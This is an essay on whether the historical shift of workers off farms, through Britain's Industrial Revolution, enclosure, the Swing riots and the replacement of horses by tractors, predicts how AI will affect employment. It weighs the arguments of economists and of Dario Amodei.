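New work tends to go to the young and the educated. In the surveys from 2011 to 2023, workers under thirty were the age group most likely to have new job titles, and workers with advanced degrees were 2.9 percentage points more likely to have them than otherwise similar high school graduates. Autor and colleagues also followed the same people from the 1940 census to the 1950 census. Of those doing new work in 1940, 19.0 percent were doing new work in 1950, compared with 7.2 percent of those who had started in older kinds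 of jobs. Displaced workers can still take older kinds of jobs that other people have left, so these figures don't mean that they stayed unemployed.

New work pays somewhat more at first, but the advantage fades. People with job titles added between 2000 and 2018 earned about 5 percent more than similar workers in older jobs, while people with titles from the 1970s earned slightly less. The researchers think employers pay extra for scarce skills until enough people learn them.

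Wages in general also don't have to keep up with productivity. George expects productivity gains to raise demand for labor. Autor and colleagues reply that demand for labor rises in proportion to productivity only if the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers, stays constant. The US labor share has fallen by about 6 percentage points, or a tenth, since the early 2000s.

It is also uncertain whether what created new work in the past will do so again. In 1950, the share of workers in new job titles was 0.35 percentage points higher in counties where the government had financed large factories during the Second World War than in similar counties. There had been no difference in 1940. Competition from Chinese imports, by contrast, slowed the appearance of new job titles in the occupations it affected. New work depended on someone wanting to pay for it, and the loss of old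 jobs was not enough to create it.

### Whether people stay better or cheaper than machines

Above all, George's view depends on people remaining better or cheaper than machines at enough of the new work, because new demand creates a job only when hiring a person is the best or cheapest way to meet it. Pessimists don't have to assume, as George says they must, that "human wants and ideas suddenly freeze". Wants could grow forever while machines satisfied nearly all the new ones. Autor and colleagues similarly call the standard reply to the lump of labor fallacy "not as ironclad as it may appear". When AT&T installed mechanical telephone switches between 1920 and 1940, callers still wanted connections, but the number of local operators fell by 50 to 80 percent within a decade in the cities that switched.

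Even if machines are better at every job, people can still be worth hiring where the machines' advantage is smallest, though perhaps at a low wage. Tractors clearly left other work for people, because a tractor couldn't type a letter or nurse a patient.

Autor relied on a similar premise in 2015, when he argued that computers take over routine tasks and make people's problem-solving, adaptability and creativity more valuable. That described software that followed explicit rules well, but it fits current AI less well. Jason Furman, who ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, argues in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026) that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's staff of thirty-five did. Those staff were skilled economists doing varied work, the sort of job that was supposed to be safe. Furman admits that he may be wrong,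 and he treats whether AI should replace such people as a separate question.

George's best evidence for the premise is that executives on earnings calls mention AI helping workers about eight times as often as replacing them. This is weak evidence of what better systems will do, and executives have reasons to prefer the friendlier description.

Esposito and Zhang partly assume in their economic model that AI will lead to new work, because every product needs a fixed amount of paid human labor to maintain it, however good AI becomes. If machines could do that maintenance too, new products would create less work for people. In one version of the model, a sudden 50 percent improvement in AI's efficiency cuts paid working hours by 4.6 percent, and hours recover in about three years as existing firms expand and new products arrive. When the improvement is spread over seven years, hours never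 fall by more than about a quarter of a percent, which is too small a drop to detect in the payroll data so far.

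## The view that the transition is a warning: Britain's long wait for higher wages

George counts jobs, while people who find the comparison with farming alarming look at what the jobs paid and how long workers waited for a raise. They mostly accept that new jobs came. The best known of them are Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, two MIT economists who shared the Nobel prize in 2024, and Carl Benedikt Frey of Oxford, who wrote *The Technology Trap* (2019). Their main example is Britain between about 1780 and 1850, when output grew and there was no mass unemployment, but most workers' pay bought little more than before.

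Much of this example concerns cotton rather than farming. Britain was already well into its shift away from farm work by 1801, when only 36 percent of its workers were in agriculture. The average wage figures cover the whole economy, and the most famous victims were weavers. Two episodes do concern farming: the enclosure of common land and the arrival of threshing machines.

### Ricardo and the handloom weavers

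David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, at first thought that machines were good for workers. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that "machinery did not lessen the demand for labor". Two years later he added a chapter called "On Machinery" to his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* and said he had changed his mind. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* quotes his new view that whatever raises a country's net revenue may also "render the population redundant". In a June 1821 letter he wrote that if machines could do everything workers did, "there would be no demand for labor".

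Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, suggest that the handloom weavers changed David Ricardo's mind about machinery. The weavers worked cotton at home, and machines at first made them prosperous. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and about 300 hours by 1795. The cheaper yarn created more work for weavers, so former spinners took up the loom, and the number of handloom weavers grew from 108,000 in 1788 to 184,000 in 1806. Spinning machines had raised demand for the weavers' work, but the power loom, which factory owners adopted in growing numbers after 1813, replaced it.

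Handloom weavers earned an average of 240 old pence a week in 1806 and 99 in 1820. A parliamentary committee later calculated that a week's earnings would buy an average of 281 pounds of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat around 1800, and 103 pounds around 1820. Yet more than 200,000 people were still weaving by hand in the early 1830s. Some hated factory discipline, and Lancashire had little other work. Factory pay was also low, at 121 pence a week in 1806 and 124 in 1820.

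The power loom can't explain the whole collapse in weavers' pay. Britain had only 14,150 power looms in 1820, and about 11,000 people wove in factories, compared with 240,000 at home. In the first decade of the century, a power loom was hardly faster than a handloom. Overcrowding probably caused much of the early decline, because weaving was easy to learn and people kept joining the trade as its pay fell. MIT Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026) dates the weavers' decline from the time when factory machines became dominant. That dating fits the years after 1820 better than the years before Ricardo wrote his chapter.

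Ricardo's own reasons are uncertain too. He joined a parliamentary committee on poor relief in 1819, the year cavalry broke up a huge demonstration for political reform in Manchester, so he must have known about the weavers. But Acemoglu and Johnson admit that nobody has identified the moment he changed his mind. The historian Joel Mokyr sees a milder change in the chapter. He thinks Ricardo still expected higher productivity to lead to more saving and eventually more demand for labor, which would mean he had mainly become less optimistic about the wait.

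The machines that first enriched weavers were followed by machines that impoverished them. Hurst and Misra worry that workers now assisted by AI systems could face the same reversal.

Acemoglu and Johnson also explain why higher productivity need not raise wages. Employers hire based on how much one more worker would add to output, and automation can reduce that amount even while it raises average output per worker. Suppose ten people in a workshop make 100 shirts a day, and a machine then lets five people make 200. Output per worker has risen from 10 shirts to 40, but the owner has no reason to hire a sixth person unless customers want more shirts or there is a new task for that person. Wages rise if enough new tasks appear, in the workshop or elsewhere. Acemoglu and Johnson think few appeared in Britain before the railways.

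### Engels' pause

The weavers were an extreme case. To find out how workers did in general, economic historians compare real wages with output per worker. Robert Allen's *Engels' pause* (2009) gave the period its name, after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book described the misery of English workers while industrialists grew rich.

| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
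| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

Allen built these figures from other historians' estimates. To calculate output per worker, he took Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley's estimates of national income, which exist only for a few years such as 1780, 1801 and 1831, filled in the years between, and divided the results by estimates of the number of people at work. For wages, he took Charles Feinstein's series for the average earnings of manual workers, adjusted it for the cost of living, and raised it by a constant 14 percent to cover salaried and self-employed people. He calculated profits as what remained after subtracting wages and land rents from national income. By this method, the rate of profit doubled, from about 10 percent in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 percent by the middle of the nineteenth. Because profits are a remainder, any error in the estimates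 of wages or output produces an error in profits.

Frey relies on the same figures. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, says that Frey treats the period as a warning about AI because wages stagnated while the share of national income going to profits doubled in four decades. The trap in Frey's title is political, because people who expect a machine to ruin them may try to stop it, even if it would make their grandchildren richer.

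Crafts thinks the warning is overdone. He recalculates the growth of output per worker between 1780 and 1840 as 39 percent, using Allen's method. He also points out that the 12 percent figure for wage growth relies on Feinstein's cost-of-living index, and that Allen's revised index gives 18 percent. These corrections shrink the gap between output growth and wage growth from 34 percentage points to 21.

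Other wage series close the gap further. Over the same sixty years, real wages grew by 35 percent according to Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, and by 46.5 percent according to Gregory Clark, who argues that workers gained more from the industrial revolution than anyone else. Clark's result comes largely from a new index of consumer prices. Allen accepts some of its components but says that others are worse than Feinstein's, and that combining the best of both gives an index close to Feinstein's. He also rejects Clark's lower estimate of economic growth, which depends partly on rents that charities charged new tenants. During inflation, new tenants pay more than existing ones, so these rents make the country look too rich in 1801 and its later growth look too slow.

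The two sides are closer on timing. Acemoglu and Johnson, who prefer Allen's prices, note that real wages barely rose until well into the 1810s on Clark's figures and until the middle or late 1820s on the others. Even on the most optimistic figures, workers waited decades after the first spinning mills opened for their wages to rise much.

Crafts's second objection concerns who gained. Workers care what their wages will buy, which in 1820 meant mostly food and rent, while employers care how wages compare with the price of what they sell. These two measures diverged because British cotton goods became much cheaper and food did not. Crafts argues that calculating workers' share of national income requires the prices of everything the country produced. On that basis, he finds that the labor share rose from 55.8 percent in 1800 to 59.2 percent in 1840, while Allen has it falling to 49 percent.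 Profits did grow, but at the expense of landlords, whose share fell from 21.8 percent in 1770 to 8.5 percent in 1860.

On this account, wages grew slowly because there was little growth to share. Output per worker rose by only 16 percent in the fifty years after 1770. Steam power, the most famous technology of the age, added about 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1800 and 1830. If this is right, we can't learn from Britain what happens when a technology raises productivity quickly and its owners keep the gains, which is what people fear from AI. But workers still gained little, since by Crafts's own figures their earnings in 1830 bought just 14 percent more than in 1770.

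### Population, war and the price of food

Besides machines, population growth and expensive food held wages down. The population grew by 0.36 percent a year between 1700 and 1770 and by 1.13 percent a year over the next fifty years. Crafts estimates that in a pre-industrial economy, such growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter by 1820. Instead they rose by almost 12 percent, which he considers a good result. Bad harvests and the wars with France made food expensive, and the Corn Laws (tariffs on imported grain) kept it expensive until 1846.

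Allen tests some of these explanations with a mathematical model of the economy. In the model, new technology is of little use without more capital, which includes mills and machines as well as houses and drains in the towns around them. Workers are too poor to save, so the money comes from landowners and capitalists, who save 14 to 20 percent of their income. Better technology makes capital scarce and profits high. Capitalists invest part of these profits, and after some decades the stock of capital catches up with the technology. After that, wages rise along with output.

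When Allen runs the model without population growth, the pause disappears, because the country no longer has to house and equip so many new people. Without faster technical progress, the model produces no growth and no rise in inequality. Population growth seems to have been necessary for the pause but not sufficient, since the population grew just as fast after 1860 and wages rose anyway. The model reproduces the timing without wars or the Corn Laws, so Allen suspects that they were incidental. That goes a little too far, because they may still have made matters worse.

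Rich countries today have slow population growth, so this part of the British explanation applies poorly to them. The need for capital may apply better, since AI requires enormous spending on chips and data centers.

### Enclosure

Farming changed in this period partly because Parliament changed who controlled the land. In 1750, more than a third of English parishes still had open fields and commons, according to the Hoover Institution. A villager might own several strips scattered across three large fields. Villagers also had rights to graze animals on shared land, cut turf for fuel and dig clay for building. Reorganizing a whole parish required every landowner's consent.

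Parliament removed that obstacle. NBER's *Enclosure of Rural England Boosted Productivity and Inequality* explains that the owners of three quarters of the land by value could petition for an act to enclose all of it, even if their neighbors objected. Commissioners then heard claims, abolished the common rights and gave each owner a compact farm. The owners paid for the lawyers, surveyors, roads and fences. The bill for a 20-acre farm could be £240, almost five times what it earned in a year, and some smallholders probably had to sell.

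Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2024), in *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures*, compared 1,163 parishes that enclosed by act of Parliament between 1750 and 1830 with about 2,500 that did not. Parishes with the most to gain were the most likely to apply, so a simple comparison would be misleading. The researchers therefore used the success rate of neighboring parishes' petitions, which helps predict whether a parish enclosed but should have nothing to do with how good its land was. Committees made up largely of local members of Parliament checked each bill against a long list of rules, and petitions from some areas passed more often than petitions from others for procedural reasons.

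By this method, enclosure raised wheat yields by 45 percent. It also raised inequality in the value of landholdings by 22 points on the Gini scale, which runs from 0 (all holdings are equal) to 100 (one owner has everything). The average parish was already at 74. The yield estimate applies only to parishes that might or might not have been enclosed. For all parishes together, Heldring and colleagues estimate a gain of about 10 or 11 percent. Earlier estimates by modern historians range from almost nothing to about 25 percent, while Arthur Young, who wrote about farming at the time, put the gain in wheat yields at 50 percent. The inequality figure leaves out people who owned no land, such as a laborer who had kept a cow on the common.

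Karl Marx argued that enclosure drove rural people into the factories. Heldring and colleagues find some support for this, since more people left enclosed parishes and those who left were more likely to move to industrial areas. But they were more likely to do so mostly because their parishes were closer to those areas, and they were no more likely than other migrants to work in manufacturing. Allen rejects Marx's claim outright, partly because poor relief paid men to stay in the countryside. Both accounts could be partly right, since many of the people who left their parishes may have stayed in farm work.

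Enclosure is an awkward parallel for AI because it transferred legal rights and involved no new machine. But it shows that farm output could rise while some villagers became poorer, and that the losses depended on whose claims the commissioners recognized.

### Threshing machines and the Captain Swing riots

Threshing machines are a closer match. Threshing separates grain from the husks. Farm laborers did this by beating the crop with a flail, and the work provided up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered machine multiplied output per worker by about five and a water-powered one by about ten, and women and boys could operate them. From August 1830, laborers across England burned barns, attacked officials and broke machines in more than 3,000 incidents. These became known as the Swing riots, after their mythical leader, Captain Swing. Laborers attacked 514 threshing machines in the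 second half of that year. The army restored order, and a special commission sentenced 252 people to death.

Historians had long blamed the riots on threshing machines, along with bad weather, a bad harvest, poor relief and news of revolution in France. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, measured how much the machines contributed. They searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned threshing machines, added machines described in farm surveys, and matched them with riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6 percent of the parishes with no recorded machine and in 26.1 percent of those with at least one.

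Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, or something else about a parish may have led to both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth addressed these possibilities by comparing parishes with different soils. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil, and they had fewer riots. Before 1830, soil had made no clear difference to unrest.

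The simple comparison, with controls for things like population density, links each additional machine to about 0.35 to 0.39 more riots. The soil-based estimate is 6.4 to 6.6, which is hard to believe if taken literally. Most of the difference probably comes from machines missing from the records. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those parishes had advertisements that mentioned one. If the records include about one machine in nine, each recorded machine represents about nine real ones, and the effect falls to roughly 0.7 riots per machine. That is still more than twice the average of 0.3 riots per parish.

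The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns as in the more distant half. Laborers near a town could leave, which fits Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke's point that jobs elsewhere pulled people off farms. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the land, perhaps because laborers there had no cow or garden to fall back on. Caprettini and Voth treat both results as suggestive, since they couldn't use the soil method on the smaller samples.

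The study measures anger better than hardship. The researchers report winter unemployment of 7.6 percent where the machines had spread and 5.5 percent elsewhere, but average winter unemployment in their data is 12.8 percent, so these figures are probably the increase from summer to winter. Either way, the gap between the two groups of places is about two percentage points. A modest rise in unemployment seems to have been enough to set off the largest wave of unrest in English history, among people who were already poor.

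### Whether institutions made the difference

Acemoglu and Johnson give two reasons why British wages eventually grew faster than output. After about 1850, new technologies created more tasks for people, including in railways, machine repair, design and office work. Workers also gained the power to demand a share of the proceeds. Before 1832, fewer than one man in ten could vote, the law stopped workers from bargaining together, and factory owners quietly agreed not to hire people who had quit a neighboring mill. Knowable Magazine lists some of the reforms that followed: seats in Parliament for industrial cities in 1832, limits on child labor in 1833, and the end of the Corn Laws.

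According to a summary from the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, which Acemoglu and Johnson helped to direct, the lesson for AI is that wages may not rise if companies use it mainly to automate work. Even if companies use it to create new tasks, workers will need bargaining power to benefit.

The dates fit the first reason better than the second. Historians broadly agree that real wages were growing steadily by the late 1830s. Most working men in the towns could not vote until 1867, and unions had no secure legal standing until 1871. Political power may explain why wages kept rising and why factories became safer, but it came too late to start the recovery. Allen's model produces the recovery without politics, because capital catches up with technology. The warning therefore draws on two different theories. If Allen is right, the wait ends once investors have built enough capital,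 whereas Acemoglu and Johnson think it can go on indefinitely if companies choose the wrong technologies and workers can't object.

The United States is another test of whether institutions mattered. Between 1910 and 1940, as farming's share of the labor force fell quickly, American towns and counties rapidly built public high schools. According to the economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz, about 9 percent of American eighteen-year-olds had graduated from high school in 1910, and about half had by 1940. Farm states such as Iowa and Kansas were among the leaders. Graduates could take the growing number of clerical and sales jobs, which gave farmers' daughters who could type and keep accounts a way to leave farming that their mothers hadn't had.

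This supports the view that the good outcome took deliberate public effort, but it is weaker evidence that the outcome depended on schools. Office jobs gave families a reason to want schooling, so schools may have expanded because of the jobs as much as they helped fill them. Graduation also rose in the 1930s partly because teenagers couldn't find work. And Britain's real wages more than doubled between 1840 and 1900 without a similar rise in graduation. Allen leaves education out of his model because literacy and schooling increased so little during the industrial revolution.

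High schools also mainly helped people who had not yet started work. A farmhand who was forty when the local school opened was too old to enroll, though his children might benefit.

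## The view that AI differs because it can replace labor in general

George expects AI to lead to new work, while Acemoglu and Johnson think good new work could take decades to arrive. All three assume that people will do the new work once it exists. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, doubts this. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he accepts that the farm transition ended well and that the amount of work to be done is not fixed, but he would "bet pretty strongly against" the same outcome with AI.

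His argument is about what he calls powerful AI, meaning systems that are smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, can work alone on a computer for days or weeks, and run in millions of copies. He thinks they could be only one or two years away, but says they could also take much longer.

### The farm story in stages

Amodei describes the mechanization of farming in three stages. First, better plows made farmers faster at part of their job, and their wages rose. Then threshing machines and seed drills took over whole tasks. Farmers did a shrinking share of the work but produced more per hour, so their wages kept rising, and perhaps their numbers did too. Finally, tractors and combines did almost all the work, farm employment collapsed, and people moved into factories and later into offices.

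A machine that does one task can help workers who have other tasks to do. This fits the United States fairly well, since the number of American farm workers grew until 1910, through decades in which farms used horse-drawn machinery. It fits England badly, because threshing machines took away laborers' winter work when farms had little else for them to do, which helped set off the Swing riots.

Amodei also says wages rise in line with national output after short-term disruptions. British wages lagged far behind output for sixty years, according to Allen's figures. Both mistakes make the farm transition look gentler than it was, so correcting them narrows the contrast he draws with AI.

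### Four differences between AI and farm machines

AI is improving much faster than farm machinery did. Amodei points to programming, where in two years models went from barely finishing a line of code to writing nearly all the code for some engineers. In 2025 he predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. By Lebergott's figures, the number of American farm workers took about fifty years to halve after 1910. Amodei concedes that speed makes a transition more painful without making it permanent. His prediction will look wrong if employers are still hiring about as many junior lawyers, analysts and consultants in 2030 as they did in 2025.

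Amodei's most important claim concerns what he calls cognitive breadth. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law require similar general abilities, so people who can't find work in one field can try another. If AI takes over all three at once, they have no similar field to try. He adds that AI will also be good at the new jobs that would normally appear as old ones vanish. He therefore calls it "a general labor substitute for humans", meaning it can do nearly all the work people can do.

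Amodei says farmers could switch to the "relatively similar" work of operating factory machines. But much of the work that replaced farming was in offices, shops and services, and had little in common with farm work. The people who left farms, or their children, adapted to a bigger change than he suggests. That is a reason to expect people to adapt again, although AI now does many of those office jobs well.

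The best evidence against the cognitive breadth argument would be new kinds of jobs in which employers keep hiring people at good pay after trying AI. Low unemployment today is weaker evidence. Fortune (2026) reports that Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, found no relative rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI, and says this is hard to reconcile with AI already replacing labor wholesale. But Amodei had already agreed in January that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet.

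He also expects AI to climb what he calls the ability ladder. In programming, models went from mediocre to strong to very strong, and he sees the same progression beginning in other office work. A farmhand could learn a new trade, but a person can't easily become more intelligent, so Amodei worries about an "underclass" of people who are unemployed or very badly paid. The economist John Horton, in *AI, Labor, and the Parable of the Horse*, predicts nearly the reverse. He thinks the workers most at risk are highly paid specialists such as accountants, because they could find few other jobs at similar pay without a lot of retraining. Amodei would be wrong on this point if mainly these specialists lost their jobs while people in less demanding work kept theirs. His example of entry-level professionals doesn't support his worry well, since junior lawyers and consultants are mostly able people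 who lack experience.

The last difference is that AI companies can quickly fill the gaps in what their systems can do. If a machine makes widgets but somebody has to load the raw material, the loader still has a job, and may be needed more as output grows. Amodei says such gaps will not protect workers from AI for long. Developers measure each model's weaknesses, collect tasks it fails, and train the next model on them. Early image generators drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, and many people wrongly thought the flaw was permanent.

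An AI weakness that survived many releases, despite serious efforts to fix it, would be evidence against his view. So would jobs that AI didn't take over for reasons other than ability. The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *You are not a horse*, mentions surgery, aviation and structural engineering, where legal liability alone is likely to keep people involved, since a better model doesn't change who is liable for a failure.

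Amodei's argument depends mainly on AI's breadth and its ability to fill gaps. If AI differed from past technologies only in speed, employment could still recover after a hard transition. If it differed only in replacing less able workers first, the result could be greater inequality in an economy with plenty of jobs.

He replies briefly to several objections. In his view, slow adoption will "merely buy us time", and physical jobs will be safe only until AI speeds up the development of robots. Comparative advantage, the principle that people can gain from trading even with someone who is better at everything, may leave human wages very low. He is less sure about work that benefits from a human touch. His evidence includes the experience of his sister, who found that Claude had a better bedside manner than her care providers during a difficult pregnancy. This is weak evidence of how many patients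 would share her preference, because it is one person's experience with a product made by her family's company.

### Jevons' paradox and Amdahl's law

By May 2026, Amodei seemed more optimistic. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports on an event in New York where he appeared with Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase. Amodei said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, people do the other 10 percent, which expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive. Dimon cited agriculture, electricity and the internet as evidence that capitalism is good at recreating jobs.

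Amodei referred to two principles. Amdahl's law, from computer science, says that the slowest part of a system limits how fast the whole can go. Applied to a job, it gives a simple formula. If machines do a fraction *p* of the work in no time at all, and the worker spends the whole day on the rest, then:

maximum output per worker = 1 ÷ (1 − *p*) times the old output

When 90 percent of the work is automated, output can rise to at most ten times its old level, and at 99 percent it can rise to a hundred times. When all of the work is automated, no worker is needed and this limit disappears.

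The other principle is Jevons' paradox, which George also uses. Amodei was recalling arguments by the economists Alex Imas of the University of Chicago and Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo Global Management. Fortune (2026) explains that in Slok's version, labor plays the role of coal, so when AI makes professional work cheaper, customers buy more of it and firms hire more people.

As with food, employment rises only if demand grows faster than productivity. If lawyers become ten times as productive and clients want only three times as much legal work, seven in ten lawyers lose their jobs. The comparison with coal also assumes that labor remains necessary, just as even the most efficient steam engine needed coal.

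Amodei's May remarks don't change his argument much. In his January essay, he had already described the middle stage of farm mechanization using the example of a job that is 90 percent automated. He had also written that companies can choose between doing the same work with fewer people and doing more with the same number, a point he repeated in May. In the essay, the middle stage ends when machines can also do the remaining 10 percent of the job. Lichtenberg doesn't report him saying that AI will stop short of that.

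His emphasis had changed by May, when his caveat was that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause a "big disruption". In January he had said that speed explains a painful transition but not a permanent loss of work. Someone who heard only the May remarks could reasonably conclude that he expected a recovery. Lichtenberg suggests that he may have changed his mind, or that gloomy forecasts had become a political liability for Anthropic.

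### Leontief's horses

Tractors replaced animals as well as people, and the animals did not find other work. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), the Nobel laureate economist Wassily Leontief predicted that human labor would lose its place as the most important factor in production, much as horses had lost theirs on farms. Conversable Economist (2016) quotes a 1982 passage in which he argued that past experience was no longer a reliable guide, because machines were beginning to replace the functions of the human nervous system as well as muscle. He expected computers to do simple mental tasks first and then increasingly complex ones, a progression close to Amodei's ability ladder.

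Technological progress increased the demand for horses until the tractor arrived. According to Albrecht, the number of horses in the United States rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920. Railways replaced horses on long journeys but created work for them carrying goods and passengers onward from stations. Horses also pulled reapers and other new farm machines. In 1900, someone could have concluded from the previous sixty years that machines were good for horses.

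*Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) reports that the number of horses and mules on farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and had fallen below 3 million by 1960. Earlier machines had each taken over some of the jobs horses did while increasing the need for horses in others. The internal combustion engine could eventually do nearly all of those jobs.

Leontief noticed that productivity figures did not reveal this. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), he pointed out that if the harvest stays the same while the number of horses falls, the harvest per horse rises. By this measure, horses became more productive as tractors replaced them. He described the same pattern among telephone operators. A million long-distance calls had required several thousand operators thirty years earlier, several hundred a decade later, and a few dozen by the time he wrote. Calls per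 operator would keep rising until one operator was left, and become infinite once that operator was discharged. Rising output per worker is therefore consistent with both the middle and final stages of Amodei's story.

Leontief's forecasts about human workers were premature. In 1952 he wrote that he did not see how new industries could employ everybody who wanted a job, as Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016) note in *The race between machines and humans*. His error is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but someone who predicted in 1850 that working horses would disappear would also have seemed wrong for seventy years.

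### Why horses lasted so long

Horses disappeared slowly even after the tractor arrived. The table combines several of Olmstead and Rhode's series. The first two figures in the last row are for 1959.

| Year | Farms with a tractor | Farms with horses or mules | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 3.6% | about 93% | 10.8% |
| 1930 | 13.5% | 79.9% | 40.0% |
| 1940 | 23.1% | 71.5% | 64.8% |
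| 1950 | 46.9% | 54.0% | 87.7% |
| 1960 | 72.3% | 30.6% | 96.6% |

Early tractors were huge and could do only some of a horse's work. They could plow and harrow but not cultivate a field where crops were already growing. The McCormick-Deering Farmall of 1924 could do this, and it could also power the equipment it towed. Rubber tires, which one manufacturer introduced on its new models in 1932, made tractors useful for hauling. Within six years, 95 percent of new American tractors had them. By the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses, although most still kept them.

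Amodei's fourth difference is partly a similarity, because tractor makers also learned what their machines couldn't do and redesigned them. That took about thirty years, and AI companies do the same much more quickly.

Between 1915 and 1925, the price of a mature horse also fell by more than half, after adjusting for inflation. Tractors made horses cheaper to keep for a while, because they raised farm output and freed land that had grown feed, which pushed down crop prices. *Jobs threatened by machines* (2016), a newspaper column about Leontief's comparison, argues that feeding horses less oats might have delayed their replacement but would not have prevented it. Leontief thought that a large general wage cut would likewise hold back labor-saving machines only temporarily. If machines replaced people in the same way, falling pay could keep them employed for some time, and the early damage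 would not show up in unemployment figures.

The clearest early sign was a drop in breeding. Olmstead and Rhode found that when the price of a grown horse fell by 10 percent relative to the cost of raising one, and stayed down, breeders cut the number of colts relative to the herd by about 7 to 9 percent. By the mid-1920s, six important breeding states typically had fewer than a third as many registered stallions and jacks (male donkeys, for breeding mules) as a decade before. More than four in five farms still had horses or mules in 1925, but the animals' average age rose from about nine years in 1923 to more than twelve and a half in 1935.

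Farmers stopped replacing their horses long before they stopped using them. Employers can similarly keep their experienced staff and hire fewer young people. If AI turns out to be a general substitute for labor, entry-level hiring could fall years before widespread layoffs. Such a fall wouldn't prove that AI is a general substitute, because employers also hire fewer young people in an ordinary recession.

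### Whether people are like horses

The usual reply to Leontief is that horses could do only one kind of work. Horton says their problem was extreme specialization rather than low skill, since all they did was push and pull. A truck driver could also work as a salesman, a mechanic or a forklift operator. If trucks drive themselves, the driver can look for work in many occupations that pay about the same and require little training.

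This reply depends on AI not also replacing workers in those other occupations. Horton lists two dozen large occupations with pay near that of truck drivers. Excluding truck drivers, about 37 percent of the jobs on his list are for office clerks, secretaries, receptionists, bookkeepers and customer service representatives. AI can already do much of this work. Most of the rest is physical or face-to-face, such as construction, repair and nursing assistance. Horton's point about variety is sound, but the limits of robots are now the main protection for those workers.

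Acemoglu and Restrepo give a more general answer, arguing that people, unlike horses, have a comparative advantage in new and complex tasks. Such tasks should keep coming because automation lowers the cost of labor, which makes it more profitable to invent tasks that use labor and less profitable to automate further. The economy therefore tends to correct itself, though they add that this may fail if automation permanently becomes easier to invent than new tasks for people. Amodei's claim about cognitive breadth implies that this will happen. If a system that can do today's complex work can also learn new tasks, it will automate each one almost as soon as someone thinks of it.

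Horses also couldn't operate the machines that replaced them. A farmer with a tractor can work far more land than one with a team of horses, and a person with AI can also get more done. But the person is worth paying only if the AI needs an operator or works noticeably better with one. Albrecht, who expects many such partnerships, accepts that a person who adds only a little to what AI can do alone would not justify a wage.

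Albrecht's main argument is about what people do with the money that AI saves them. He says that for demand for human labor to collapse to zero, no dollar anyone spends could pay for human work at any point in the supply chain. Suppose AI takes over 85 percent of the economy, and workers receive at least 30 percent of what people spend on the rest:

0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045

Labor would still receive at least 4.5 percent of total spending. Albrecht calls this the lowest possible bound, but it depends on the 85 and 30 percent he assumed. If labor receives about 60 percent now, the economy would have to become thirteen times as large for workers' total pay to stay the same. At the growth of 10 to 20 percent a year that Amodei considers possible, that would take 14 to 27 years.

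Zero is also too strict a threshold, because even horses did not reach it. The United States had 5.3 million horses and other equines in 1999, according to Olmstead and Rhode, and people kept almost all of them for recreation. Those horses still had a use, but that would not reassure a worker who fears the fate of the other twenty million. Albrecht makes a better argument when he cites evidence that people buy more human services as they grow richer. He also cites a counterargument from the economist Philip Trammell, who expects an ever-growing variety of AI-made products to compete for that money, much as new soft drinks reduced the market share of the original Coca-Cola.

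Unlike horses, people can also own property and vote. Brynjolfsson and McAfee argue in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* that someone whose labor has lost its value can still live on income from capital. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* reprints part of their case. This argument is about how people could live without work, and it leaves open whether AI will replace their labor. It also applies only to people who have capital, and most people own little.

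Leontief himself wrote in 1979 that "human beings are not horses," because they can reason and, in a democracy, vote. He thought Americans had already avoided a good deal of unemployment by working less. The average week in manufacturing fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, while pay rose. The working week hardly changed after that, and he did not expect the market to shorten it again. He wanted the government to reduce working hours and support the incomes of working families. Voters could demand such policies even if AI did most of the work, though Amodei fears they will have less influence once the economy no longer needs them.

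## How long the move off the land took

*The jobs apocalypse* (The Economist, 2026) reports that agriculture's share of England's labor force has fallen steadily since the sixteenth century, without a sudden collapse. It argues that no new technology has ever spread fast enough to put large numbers of people out of work for a long time. If the farm transition ended well because it was slow, a faster one could end differently, so it matters how slow the transition was and why.

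### From steam engines to the Fordson

Steam engines were driving textile mills, ironworks and boats by the early 1800s, and engineers built the first steam engines for plowing in the 1830s. By the 1870s American farmers could buy a steam engine that moved across a field without horses, but hardly any did. *What steam power and generative AI have in common*, a newsletter essay on how machines changed farming, explains that early steam machines could weigh more than 30,000 pounds, broke down easily, and cost far too much for a small farm. Steam-powered threshers and reapers were also on sale, but farmers still needed animals to pull them, so the machines saved little. As late as 1900, manufacturers sold only a few thousand steam tractors a year.

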